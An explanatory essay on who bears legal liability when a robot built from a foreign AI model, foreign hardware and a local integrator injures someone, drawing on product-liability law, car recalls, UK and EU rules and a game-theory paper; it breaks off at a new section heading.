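# Who answers for an unsafe robot when its AI model, its hardware and its integrator come from rival countries

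## How robots came to be built from parts made in rival countries

Robots that work around people use sensors, motors and software to carry out physical tasks, such as taking a suitcase across a hotel lobby, with little or no human steering. Many newer robots, especially humanoids, have an AI model from one company and a body from another, and a third company combines them for a customer. These companies are often based in countries that restrict trade with each other, chiefly the United States and China. When such a robot injures someone, it is unclear which company should pay and whether a court could make it pay.

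The question of who answers for an unsafe robot has four broad answers. The company that sells the finished robot could answer for everything in it. The company that trained the AI model could answer for what the model makes the robot do. The victim could be free to claim against any supplier. Or a government could close its market to suppliers from rival countries, so that its courts seldom hear such cases. Choosing between these takes some knowledge of how a robot produces a movement, because each company controls a different part of that process.

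### From instruction to movement

The process starts with a robot foundation model, a large AI model that turns camera images and instructions into plans or movements. Engineers can fit it to different robot bodies. The company that trains and supplies it is the model maker. Given a picture of a lobby and the instruction to put a suitcase on the counter, the model might output the position that each joint of the arm should reach over the next second. It can output a dangerous movement even when every part of the robot works properly. It may treat a guest's sleeve as part of the suitcase, or produce a reach that would be safe in an empty room but passes through the spot where a child is standing. Such mistakes come from the model's training, not from instructions a programmer wrote, so they are hard to find by reading the code.

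The model runs on an onboard computer, where the main danger is delay. If the robot's hand is moving at one metre per second and the next command arrives a fifth of a second late, the hand travels 20 centimetres guided by an old image. An overheated chip or a second program competing for memory can cause this delay.

The low-level controller sits below the model and is software that typically runs hundreds of times a second or more. It converts the model's targets into currents for the motors, and it also keeps a walking robot upright. Engineers often put the limits on speed and force here, so this layer may be the last chance to block a bad command. A limit that is too high lets the command through. A badly tuned controller can also overshoot or shake the arm even when the command is harmless.

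The next parts are the actuators and sensors. An actuator is a motor unit, with its gears and control electronics, that moves a joint. Sensors measure the joint's angle, the force on it and the surroundings. Small errors in a joint's measured angle grow with distance from the joint, so a five-degree error in a shoulder sensor puts the hand of a 70-centimetre arm about six centimetres from where the software calculates it to be. A jammed gear can keep the robot gripping a person's wrist after the command to let go. A smeared camera lens is harder to trace as the cause of a fault, because it spoils the model's input and the resulting movement looks just like a mistake by the model.

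The body adds weight, hard edges and gaps between moving parts that can trap fingers. Two-legged robots also need power to stand, so pressing the emergency stop may make the robot fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The hardware maker is the company that supplies the body or its main parts, such as the actuators.

An integrator, the company that combines the model and hardware for a given use, turns them into a working product by choosing the robot's hands, setting its limits and deciding which alarms stop it. The integrator may also train the model further on examples from the site. Some hazards first appear at this stage and arise from the combination rather than from any single part. For example, the model maker may assume that the controller will reject any movement towards a person, while the hardware maker assumes that the model will never command one. Each assumption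 is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the robot with no protection against hitting people.

The finished-product maker is the company under whose name the complete robot is sold, and it may well be the integrator. The deployer is the business that uses the robot. Even if every other company was careful, the deployer can make the robot unsafe by putting a machine meant for a quiet corridor into a crowded lobby, or by skipping a software update.

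### One robot, three countries

The Isaac GR00T Reference Humanoid Robot, which the American chip company NVIDIA announced in June 2026, clearly shows the division (NVIDIA, 2026). It is a reference design, a worked-out combination of parts that others can buy or copy, and is meant for university laboratories. The chassis is the H2 from Unitree, a robot maker in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. The five-fingered hands are from Sharpa, a company based in Singapore according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). NVIDIA supplies the onboard computer, a Jetson Thor, along with the GR00T models and the software for training and testing them. The company describes Unitree and Sharpa as providing the "body" and itself as providing the "brain".

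The robot stands nearly six feet tall and weighs 150 pounds, or 68 kilograms. It has 75 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of joint movement, with 31 in the body and 22 in each hand. NVIDIA lists the arm's torque (turning force) as up to 120 newton-metres. Dividing torque by distance from the joint gives a rough estimate of the force on a person in the way. The arm could push with about 200 newtons at 60 centimetres, the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase, and with about 600 newtons at 20 centimetres. These estimates assume a steady push, and a swinging arm can hit harder. The remote control has an emergency stop.

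Even with this much published, it is unclear where one supplier's work ends and the other's begins. NVIDIA describes its computer as handling both reasoning and control, while Unitree regards at least some of the control as its own work. In May 2026 Katja Forbes, who writes about machines as customers, asked Unitree's marketing vice-president whether a robot could order its own spare parts. *We Do the Body. The Customer Does the Brain* (Forbes, 2026) reports the answer: "We do the body and the balance. Our customer does the brain." Balance is handled by the low-level controller. If a robot of this kind lurched sideways into somebody, each company could blame the other's software in good faith.

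It is also not obvious who counts as the maker of the finished product. The design carries NVIDIA's name, but Unitree was to start selling the robot in late 2026. The laboratories then add their own programs and control the robot's data and logs. After an accident, the customer would therefore probably have the best record of what the robot did, and neither NVIDIA nor Unitree would have it unless the customer handed it over.

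### Why the body and the brain came apart

Makers of factory robot arms have long sold them to specialist firms called integrators, which add tools, program the arm for one job and put a fence around it. Much of the safety came from the fence, and the program repeated the same motion all day. Newer robots are supposed to work without a fence, and can run a general AI model installed by someone other than the hardware maker.

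Forbes traces the split in its present form to four-legged robots. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, kept control of the body, fleet software and inspection AI, and more than 1,500 Spots are now in use under that arrangement. Unitree's Go2, by contrast, started at around $2,590 and came with an open software kit that let buyers install whatever they liked. Unitree later took the same approach with humanoids. Its G1 starts at about $16,000 and includes a pre-wired slot for an NVIDIA computer. Forbes puts the price of Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, at around $145,000, about nine times as much.

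That price gap probably explains more of the mixing of parts from rival countries than any strategy does. A laboratory in California that wants to test a model on ten bodies can afford ten G1s, and Unitree gets a customer without having to build a general model, the hardest part of the problem. By early 2026 Unitree had its own models and had tried one on assembly work in its factory, but it had not yet put a general model into its products at scale. It sells education versions of its humanoids that let users add their own models, programs and hardware, and standard versions that accept only the built-in commands. Some buyers therefore alter the robot at the maker's invitation, which will matter when a court has to judge whether the alteration was foreseeable.

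The dependence is mutual. In every year from 2022 on, Unitree earned more than 35% of its revenue outside China, and imports made up about a fifth of the materials it bought. Calling a robot's body "Chinese" is therefore also a simplification.

Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it may not know which robots use it. Forbes describes a small creative studio in Delhi that bought a G1, a robot from the Hangzhou company Unitree, named it Maya, and installed Google's Gemma 4 model. The model runs on the robot's own hardware, so nobody in Hangzhou can switch it off. An American company provided the voice. Maya walks the streets and talks to people, and according to Forbes, Unitree has probably never heard of it. Google and Unitree need not have any contract with each other, and only the studio chose to combine their products.

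A Chinese model can also run on Western hardware. Researchers at the Beijing company Galbot and at Peking University trained a grasping model called GraspVLA and tested it on an arm from Franka, a robot maker in Munich. That was laboratory work. Among humanoids, Chinese models on Western bodies seem much rarer than the reverse, because most humanoid bodies are Chinese.

Some companies do not split the work with other firms. Figure, an American start-up, builds both its humanoids and the model that runs them, and Forbes reports that its robots worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months. In China, UBTech sells complete systems with integration, training and after-sales service, whereas Unitree leaves all of that to its customers. *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?* cites this difference to explain why Unitree's profit margins are so much higher. A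 company that sells only bodies shifts the cost of making the robot safe in a particular place to somebody else, but it does not necessarily shift the liability.

### How many there are, and where they go

Estimates put the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 at about 15,000. Unitree says it delivered more than 5,500 to end customers, excluding robots on wheels. The Robot Report, a trade publication, puts Unitree's sales at 5,215, up from five in 2023. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, also passed 5,000. The world total is the least certain of these figures. *BCW 35*, from the newsletter Business Case Weekly, is not a strong source, but it gives Unitree 32.4% of global shipments, which would imply a total of about 17,000. On either total, Unitree and AgiBot together made 60% to 70% of the humanoids shipped that year, and China's share is higher still once UBTech and smaller Chinese makers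 are counted.

These figures don't show how many of the robots run an American model, and they don't mean that thousands of humanoids are working in hotels. About 70% of Unitree's humanoids went to universities and research institutions, according to The Robot Report. Gavin Kenneally, who runs the competing firm Ghost Robotics, told the publication that fewer than 10% of Unitree's sales were for commercial use and that most of the robots were "in labs and lobbies". As a competitor, he has an interest in saying so, but if his estimate is roughly right, Unitree sold some 500 humanoids for commercial work in 2025. Accidents involving the public should be rare for now, and courts have had few chances to rule on them.

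Unitree itself may not know much about where its robots end up. In its March 2026 filing for a share offering in Shanghai, the company stated that it "does not fully understand the specific usage scenarios of customers," according to Forbes. Forbes interprets this as a business model in which Unitree earns the margin without the liability for the intelligence. But Forbes quotes the statement without the surrounding passage, and Unitree might have written it only to explain why it cannot break its sales down by use, so it should not be treated as an admission about safety. The statement is believable because Unitree sells through distributors, its own web shop and Amazon, as well as through sales staff who visit customers. A maker that sells through a web shop has little way of learning that a buyer has put the robot behind a reception desk, and it cannot easily warn that buyer about a fault.

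### Fault, defects and who pays in the end

General law on accidents and products already covers robots, so a person injured by a humanoid can sue without a humanoid-specific statute. But that law is hard to apply to a product with this many makers. Forbes calls the division between body and brain "a legal vacuum dressed as an engineering decision", which is fair as a description of humanoid-specific rules. In May 2026 the first international safety standard for walking robots was still a draft.

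The oldest legal route is negligence, which requires the victim to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Negligence would be easy to prove against an integrator that never tested its robot near people, but hard to prove against a model maker that ran every known test and whose model still produced one dangerous movement.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however careful it was. The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. In EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. American courts usually sort defects into three kinds: a flaw in the individual item, such as a cracked gear; an unsafe design, which every copy shares; and missing or inadequate warnings. A harmful movement by an AI model fits unsafe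 design better than an individual flaw, since every robot with that version runs the same model.

Whoever pays the victim may have a claim, called recourse, against others who share the blame. Suppose an integrator pays a victim €400,000 and a court later finds the model maker 60% responsible. The integrator can claim €240,000 from the model maker. If the model maker is abroad and refuses to pay, or has gone bankrupt, the integrator bears that loss as well as its own share. The victim has the money either way, so a rule can work well for victims and still leave the cost with a company that had little to do with the accident.

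All of this concerns compensation after an injury. Other laws, including the EU AI Act, require companies to test and document a product, provide instructions and sometimes get an outside inspection before they sell it. Public authorities enforce these duties by fining companies or taking products off the market. The fines go to the state, not the victim. A breach can help a victim prove a defect or a lack of care, but a robot that meets every requirement may still be defective, and its maker may still have to pay compensation.

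### A broken arm in Munich

An invented case makes it possible to compare the four answers on the same facts. A hotel in Munich keeps a humanoid at its reception desk to handle luggage. As the robot sets a suitcase on the counter, a guest reaches for the handle. The robot's arm swings back and breaks the guest's arm. The guest is a surgeon who cannot operate for many months, and the loss, mostly income, comes to €400,000. (The victim is a guest because in both Germany and the United States an injured receptionist would normally go first to a workplace accident scheme, which follows rules of its own.)

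The robot's foundation model is American, and its body, including the actuators, is Chinese. A German integrator bought the body, licensed the model, set the force limits and sold the robot under its own name to the hotel, which is the deployer. The integrator is therefore also the maker of the finished product.

In the second version, the hotel is in Ohio and the integrator is American, but the guest, the injury and the sum are the same. The robot entered the country before the US banned new foreign-made robots. The Chinese hardware maker is the only foreign supplier, whereas the Munich version has two, one of them from a country that Germany counts as an ally.

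The cause of the accident has not been established. The model may have mistaken the guest's hand for part of the suitcase. A joint sensor in the Chinese arm may have drifted by a few degrees. The integrator may have set the force limit for heavy luggage without considering the people who collect it, or the hotel may have moved the robot closer to the counter than the manual allows. Two of these problems, each harmless alone, may have occurred together. On the day of the accident, the guest knows none of this. The robot carries the German integrator's name, and the guest has probably never heard of the companies that made the model and the hardware.

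## The case for holding the maker of the finished robot responsible

Supporters of the first answer think the German integrator should pay the guest in Munich, because it chose the parts and put its own name on the robot. If the integrator answers for the whole robot, the guest need not find out which part failed. The guest must still prove a defect, but an arm that swings into a person reaching for a suitcase is unsafe whether the fault is in the model, a joint sensor or the force limit. The companies, which have logs and engineers that the guest lacks, can argue about the cause afterwards.

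Holding the integrator liable could also help prevent accidents. The integrator is the only company that sees both the model and the body, so it is best placed to notice hazards that arise only from the combination, and it can lower an operating limit, change a supplier or refuse a sale. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent an accident at the least expense the "cheapest cost avoider". On this theory, that party should be liable because it will then spend money on safety wherever that costs less than paying for accidents.

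American law already holds a manufacturer liable for its product even when the whole fault lies in a component from another company. According to the National Law Review's *How Far Is Too Far?*, a manufacturer that builds in the component effectively "buys" the liability that comes with it. Whether this is fair to the manufacturer depends on whether it can get the money back, which the car industry has tested on the largest scale.

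### How car makers and their suppliers divide the work

A car maker buys complete systems, such as battery modules, from "tier one" suppliers, which buy parts from tier two suppliers, and so on. The car maker may therefore have no contract with the company whose part failed.

Car makers and their suppliers divide the safety work on electronics and software in writing. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, requires customer and supplier to sign a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager on each side, lists who does which analysis and test, and sets out the documents each must hand over. If a car maker decides that the brakes must never apply themselves at speed, for example, it gives the brake supplier that requirement, with a grade from A to D for how strict the work must be. The supplier designs to the requirement and returns its test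 evidence, and the car maker checks that the unit still meets the requirement once it is in the car.

A supplier that designs a part before knowing which car it will go into must write down its assumptions about the car, and the car maker must check each one. The same practice would be useful in robotics. If a model maker had to write "we assume the controller rejects any movement towards a person", the integrator could check this and find out if the controller doesn't reject such movements.

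The standard would not solve the whole problem. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a model that mistakes a hand for a suitcase handle may be running exactly as its maker trained it to. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are still unsafe. The agreement also doesn't settle who pays, which depends mostly on the supply contract. In that contract, the supplier often promises to cover the buyer's costs if the part is defective, which is called an indemnity.

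Under US recall law, the vehicle manufacturer is responsible for any safety defect in the vehicle or its original equipment. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, states this rule in *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and noncompliance responsibility* (2025) has the same wording. An engine maker once asked NHTSA what would happen if a fan inside its engine were defective and the fan's manufacturer refused to report it. The agency replied that the vehicle makers would have to recall and repair the fan.

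If a defective part went into cars from several makers, both the supplier and each car maker must file a report within five working days of deciding that the defect affects safety. The car maker has to name the company that made the part and, once known, the country where it was made, and the supplier has to name every manufacturer that bought it. These reports let the regulator quickly trace a bad part to the cars that contain it. No US recall law written for robots requires them.

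### A supplier that paid and a supplier that went bankrupt

In July 2021 General Motors (GM) recalled some of its Chevrolet Bolt electric cars because their batteries could catch fire, and in August it extended the recall to every Bolt it had made, about 143,000 cars. GM expected the recall to cost $2.0 billion. In October General Motors (2021) announced that its battery supplier, the South Korean group LG, would reimburse it, and GM booked a recovery of $1.9 billion.

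That sum was an estimate, and the amount LG paid is harder to establish. According to Transport Topics' *GM Gets LG to Cover $1.9 Billion in Bolt EV Recall Costs*, two LG companies set aside a total of about $918 million on the day of the announcement, only half of what GM booked. But LG does seem to have paid a good deal. In GM's accounts, the money due from all its suppliers fell from $2.04 billion at the end of 2021 to $1.18 billion a year later, although GM had added $261 million of new claims. GM therefore removed about $1.1 billion from the amount due, either because suppliers paid it or because GM lowered its estimates.

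GM also repaired about 94% of the cars covered by the two US recalls. It had repaired 53,373 of 57,414 cars in one recall by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V560* (2026), and 50,120 of 52,414 in the other by the autumn of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V650* (2025).

The recalls of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata were far larger. Takata used ammonium nitrate to inflate its airbags, and years of heat and humidity made the chemical unstable, so some airbags exploded and threw metal at the car's occupants. NHTSA counts 28 deaths and at least 400 alleged injuries in the United States, and about 67 million recalled airbags in cars from 19 manufacturers.

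Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017. Reuters' *Airbag Maker Takata Files for Bankruptcy in Japan* (2017) put the likely cost of the recalls at up to about $10 billion, while the buyer of Takata's viable operations was paying $1.6 billion. Bloomberg's *Honda, Carmakers Say They May End Up With Most Takata Costs* (2017) lists 17 car makers among the unsecured creditors, who share what is left after lenders with collateral are paid. Toyota warned that it might be unable to recover up to 570 billion yen, more than three times the sale price. Takata had pleaded guilty to fraud that February, and the court ordered it to pay $850 million into a fund for the car makers, less than a tenth of a $10 billion recall bill.

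In 2020 NHTSA directed GM to replace Takata airbag inflators in its large pickup trucks and SUVs, and GM set aside $1.1 billion to do so. Its accounts show a $1.9 billion reimbursement for the Bolt recall but none for the Takata recall.

Several things made the Bolt case easier to settle. Engineers from GM and LG spent months taking burned batteries apart and found that a fire needed two defects in the same cell, a torn tab and a folded separator. Both were manufacturing defects, so LG could hardly blame the car. LG could also afford the bill. It had good reasons to settle quickly, because it was building battery plants with GM and its battery company had put off a share offering over the recall costs.

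Takata, by contrast, had hidden the problem. It gave car makers false test data from 2000 to 2015, according to *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, and they kept fitting its inflators. An indemnity is worth only what the supplier can pay, and the bill grew beyond what Takata could cover. Takata sold to nearly every car maker, which made this worse because one defect brought claims from all its customers at once. A defect in a robot foundation model that runs on dozens of different robots could also bring many claims at once, though the largest model makers are far richer than Takata was.

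For the public, however, the two recalls worked in much the same way. Owners took their cars to a dealer and got a free repair, whether or not the supplier could pay, which is probably the best evidence for this view. But a recall repairs only the cars that owners bring in, and DealershipGuy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* reports, from CARFAX data, that more than 4.8 million vehicles still have the old inflators. The free repairs also required car makers that could absorb losses of several billion dollars.

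### One responsible company for each self-driving car

The UK has applied the same idea to software. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car to drive itself only if it names a company as the car's "authorised self-driving entity". That company must ensure the car continues to drive safely and legally while it is authorised. If it fails, the government can fine it or order it to fix the problem, and withholding safety information can be a crime. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company. The Act should make that kind of outcome less likely.

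The entity could be the company that developed the driving software rather than the car maker. It must show good repute, good financial standing and the competence to do the job. The robot rules described below contain no such financial test, which matters a great deal for small integrators.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer, rather than this company, pays the injured person first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The UK therefore makes one company responsible for safety and another for the first payment, and the victim or the regulator can easily find both. There is no equivalent of compulsory motor insurance for the hotel robot across Europe or the United States.

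### Final manufacturers and integrators of robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006, gives the main duties to the manufacturer of the finished machine. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine, draw up the declaration that it meets the EU's safety requirements and attach the CE mark. A company counts as the manufacturer if it sells the machine under its own name, even if others built most of it.

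Suppliers of "partly completed machinery" have lighter duties. The term covers an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and is meant only to be built into something else. The usual example is a robot arm with no tool and no task. Its supplier must prepare technical documents and assembly instructions and declare which safety requirements the arm already meets. The final manufacturer is responsible for meeting the remaining requirements.

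A humanoid fits these categories badly. A body that can walk and wave out of the box looks more like a complete machine, which would make the Chinese hardware maker a manufacturer too. An integrator that installs a new model might become a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification", but the Regulation uses that term only for changes the original maker did not foresee or plan. Unitree sells versions of its humanoids for buyers to modify, so it could hardly call a new model unforeseen. These questions matter little in the Munich case, because the integrator's name is on the robot.

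The foundation model fits the Regulation even less well. The Regulation covers software sold separately to perform a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the arm. A model that only plans movements is probably neither such software nor an "assembly", so its maker may have no duties under the Regulation. In that case, the integrator must vouch for the model even though the machinery rules require no one to give the integrator documentation for it.

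Engineering standards for factories also support holding the integrator responsible. ISO 10218-2, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in use and puts the integrator in charge of the safety strategy. The integrator has to assess the robot together with its tool, its workpiece and the people nearby. A companion standard, ISO 10218-1, treats the bare robot as an incomplete machine and specifies what information its maker must supply. Both standards apply to industrial settings, so they don't cover a hotel lobby, but a court might still use them to judge whether a robot was integrated carefully.

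### The component parts doctrine in American courts

In Ohio, the guest's lawyer would want to know whether the guest can also sue the suppliers. American courts generally protect them through the component parts doctrine, under which the supplier of a sound part is not liable for a defect in a product that someone else built from it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, restated the rule in 1998. The institute reasoned that suppliers would otherwise have to check all their customers' designs, which is already the job of the finished product's maker.

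The component parts doctrine does not protect a supplier whose part is defective and causes the harm. Nor does it protect a supplier that substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, if the integration made the product defective and that defect caused the injury. Helping to redesign the product around the part may count as substantial participation, but giving technical advice alone does not.

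In 2006 the New York Appellate Division decided *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc.*, a case about a machine that loaded parts at a General Motors plant. Thomas Jones went behind the safety fence while the machine was running, and its gripper arms struck him in the head and pinned him. The court dismissed the claims against Siemens and a company that wired the machine, because they had made "only nondefective component parts". The court did not discuss suppliers that take part in integration.

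The court also dismissed the claims against the German company that had designed and sold the whole system. GM had installed a sliding gate without an interlock, the switch that stops a machine when a gate opens, and expert evidence showed that the system had been safe before that change. So the maker of the finished product can also avoid liability if the customer made the machine dangerous. An integrator would try the same defence if the Ohio hotel had moved the robot too close to the counter.

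The integrator fared worse in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd*. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a car-parts factory in Michigan. The factory's affiliate had bought robots from the Japanese maker FANUC, and the Canadian company Prodomax had built them into an assembly line with separate zones. In 2015 Holbrook climbed over a lowered barrier into a zone that still had power. A robot from the next zone reached in to place a part and crushed her head.

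Prodomax argued that it could not have foreseen such misuse. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan rejected this argument, because Prodomax had installed the barriers to prevent exactly that misuse. The court refused to dismiss the product liability claims but did not decide whether the line was defective. It also ruled that the program controlling the line was a product, or part of one, under Michigan's product liability statute. That partly helped Prodomax, because it ruled out a separate negligence claim and left the statute's cap on damages in place. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) warns that the decision may be an outlier, because most courts have declined to treat software as a product.

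The robot makers had left the case by then. FANUC left by agreement between the parties, so no court ruled on its share of the responsibility. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) describes how another robot maker had won an early dismissal by showing that it was not responsible. Holbrook therefore doesn't settle how the component parts doctrine applies to robots, but it gives some support to the argument from prevention. Within hours of the death, new programming made the line power down whenever anyone opened a door. The fix changed the program that coordinated the robots, which the integrator's work had produced, and required no new robot.

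Under the doctrine, liability in the Ohio version of the accident would depend on the cause. If a joint sensor had drifted, the part itself was probably defective and the Chinese hardware maker could be liable. If the integrator had set the force limit too high, the suppliers of the body and the model would probably not be liable. A mistake by the model is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether a model that makes one dangerous reach in many thousands is a defective part or a sound part that needed a better controller around it.

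The exception for suppliers that take part in integration also gives suppliers a reason not to help. A model maker that sends engineers to Ohio to adapt its model to luggage makes the robot safer, but becomes easier to sue than one that offers only a download and a manual. NVIDIA's reference humanoid falls between these cases, since NVIDIA chose the body, hands and computer to go with its models but leaves the final programming to the buyer. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that this is substantial participation.

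### What a small integrator can do

Suppose the Munich integrator has 30 employees and sells 20 robots a year, earning €15,000 on each. The guest's €400,000 would equal 16 months of those earnings. Liability insurance could cover it, but insurers have little data for setting a price because so few humanoids have done commercial work.

The integrator cannot find the model's mistakes by reading the model, so it can only test. To be 95% confident that fewer than one suitcase in 10,000 leads to a dangerous movement, it needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without one. At two minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full working weeks, and the integrator would have to start again with each new version of the model. Even that standard is not very high, because at a rate of one in 10,000, 20 robots that each handle 100 suitcases a day would make one dangerous movement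 every five days.

A defender of this view would reply that the integrator does not need to understand the model as long as it can limit what the arm does. This is a strong reply, because factory integrators have long made unpredictable situations safe with fences, slow speeds and force limits. But the humanoid has to lift luggage, and holding up a 20-kilogram suitcase takes about 200 newtons, while the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 allows about 160 newtons for a steady squeeze on a person's forearm. A simple force limit low enough to protect the guest would therefore make the robot drop the suitcase. The controller has to subtract the suitcase's weight and react to any other resistance, which works only if the sensors are accurate. The integrator could also keep guests a metre away until the robot has let go of the suitcase, and a robot that works this way may be the better product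 for now.

Bargaining is harder still. LG had factories and a share offering to protect when GM asked for its money. A customer that licenses a model for 20 robots a year has no such leverage over the model maker and has to accept the standard terms, which may cap what it can recover. If it downloaded an open model, it may not have negotiated at all. It could sue, but a lawsuit against a much larger company is a poor substitute for an indemnity. In *FitzThors Engineering Inc v Kuka Robotics Corp*, an integrator accused the robot supplier KUKA of fraud over a sale of machinery. The judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue.

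If only the maker of the finished robot were liable, large suppliers would also have a reason to leave integration to small companies with little to lose. Requiring insurance or a financial test, as the UK does for self-driving cars, would solve much of that problem and make this view considerably stronger. Integrators would still be unable to correct the model. If the same mistake appeared in robots from 50 integrators, each could tighten its own robots' limits, but they would need the model maker to remove the cause because they lack the training data and computing power.

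## The case for holding the model maker responsible

If the model in the Munich robot sometimes treats a hand as part of a suitcase, every other robot running the same version may do the same. Supporters of model-maker liability think the American company that trained the model should pay for the injuries it causes. The integrator would still be responsible for setting a force limit too high, and the hardware maker for a sensor that drifted.

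The model maker usually knows most about how its model fails. It chose the training data, it can test the model on many different robots, and it may hear about accidents from all its customers. An integrator with 20 robots may dismiss one strange arm movement as chance, but a model maker that hears of similar movements from ten integrators can look for a pattern, retrain the model and offer the new version to every customer. Each integrator would still have to test that version, because retraining can change the robot's behaviour in other situations.

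The model maker can also spread the cost. The guest's €400,000 is more than the Munich integrator earns in a year. If the model runs on 2,000 robots, the same sum comes to €200 per robot, which the model maker could add to its licence fee. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says the companies that train the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share.

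### Who could prevent the accident most cheaply

Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider can support holding the model maker responsible, although supporters of the first answer use it against the integrator. The idea does not depend on whether someone else was more careless or closer to the accident.

Suppose the model runs on 2,000 hotel robots sold by 100 integrators and causes one injury like the surgeon's each year. (All these figures are invented.) The model maker could prevent these injuries for €150,000 a year by collecting video of people reaching for luggage and retraining the model. The integrators could prevent them by fitting every robot with an extra sensor that stops the arm near a hand, which would cost €500 per robot a year, or €1 million a year in total.

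If only the integrators are liable, they will not buy the sensors, because the sensors cost more than the €400,000 they would pay for the accident. They would do better to pay the model maker to retrain the model, which would cost each of them €1,500 a year and save each €4,000. But 100 small companies would have to find each other, agree on the cause and share the bill. If the model maker is liable, it spends €150,000 on retraining without needing anyone's agreement, and saves €400,000.

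The answer changes with other figures. If the arm is moving too fast for a lobby, the integrator can change one setting at almost no cost. The cheapest cost avoider therefore depends on the cause of the accident, which nobody knows on the day it happens. Calabresi suggested that in doubtful cases the cost should fall on the party that can most easily get others to take precautions. A model maker that licenses its model is well placed to do this because it can make a lower arm speed a condition of the licence, whereas a customer with 20 robots can't tell the model maker what to put in the training data.

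### Why weak rules for integrators can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a mathematical argument against regulating only the integrator. It treats AI product development as a game, a formal description of how players respond to each other's choices. The players are a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose model, and one or more "specialists" that adapt it for particular uses. For robots, the generalist is the model maker and the specialist is the integrator.

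The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the model maker invests in performance and safety, and the integrator looks at the result and decides how much to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Let *s₀* be the safety of the model when it leaves the model maker, *s₁* the safety of the finished product, and *δ* the model maker's share of the revenue. The profits are:

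- Model maker: *δrs₁ − c₀s₀²*
- Integrator: *(1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²*

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* set how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

In one example, *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rule, the model maker brings safety to 0.25 and the integrator adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875. Then the regulator requires the integrator to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. The model maker can now invest nothing, because it knows that the integrator will have to make up the difference. The integrator does so, since a profit of 0.0049 is better than walking away with nothing. The model maker's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

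That is a small drop, but weaker rules can cause larger ones. With these numbers, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to exactly the required level, so the worst of them cuts it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the model maker does better by investing as before. At 0.50 or above, the rule cannot lower safety, although the model maker can still push much of the work onto the integrator. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version some weak rule always backfires if both companies receive part of the revenue. The effect is larger when the model maker takes a larger share.

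Rules for both companies can work much better. If the model maker has to reach 0.5 and the integrator 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies wouldn't achieve this through a voluntary agreement, because once the model maker had invested, the integrator could earn more by doing less than it promised, and the model maker would expect that. In nearly 50,000 simulated games that included performance as well as safety, rules again backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist and were slightly weaker than what the companies would have done anyway.

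### How well the game describes robots

The result depends on both companies earning more when the product is safer. This is plausible for a hotel robot, because injuries hurt sales, but the reward is probably weaker than in the game, since buyers can't easily see how safe a robot is. The game also assumes that the companies share revenue. A licence fee per robot fits this assumption well, but a free model doesn't unless its maker earns money in some other way, such as by selling the computer that runs it. The exact shape of the costs seems to matter less, because the authors expect almost the same proof to work when costs rise with a higher power than the square.

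The assumption that fits robots worst is that safety is a single quantity the integrator can always add to. An integrator can slow the arm down, but it cannot easily teach the model to recognize a hand. If adding safety is very expensive, the integrator will give up the product unless the model maker has already provided most of the safety, which leaves the model maker less room to cut back. The backfiring effect would therefore shrink. The game also assumes that the integrator never makes the product less safe than the model it received, though a badly chosen force limit does exactly that. Finally, it assumes that every company obeys the rule exactly, so the regulator must be able to measure safety, which is hard for a model that makes one dangerous reach in 10,000.

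The paper is also about minimum standards, not compensation, so it supports the narrower conclusion that safety rules should not stop at the integrator. It doesn't prove that a model maker should pay the surgeon. The EU's Machinery Regulation may come close to stopping at the integrator if, as seems likely, it does not cover a model that only plans movements, although the EU AI Act separately imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models. Whether the machinery rules are also weak in the paper's sense depends on how much safety integrators would provide without them, which is hard to know with so few humanoids in commercial use.

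### Google as an alleged supplier of a component

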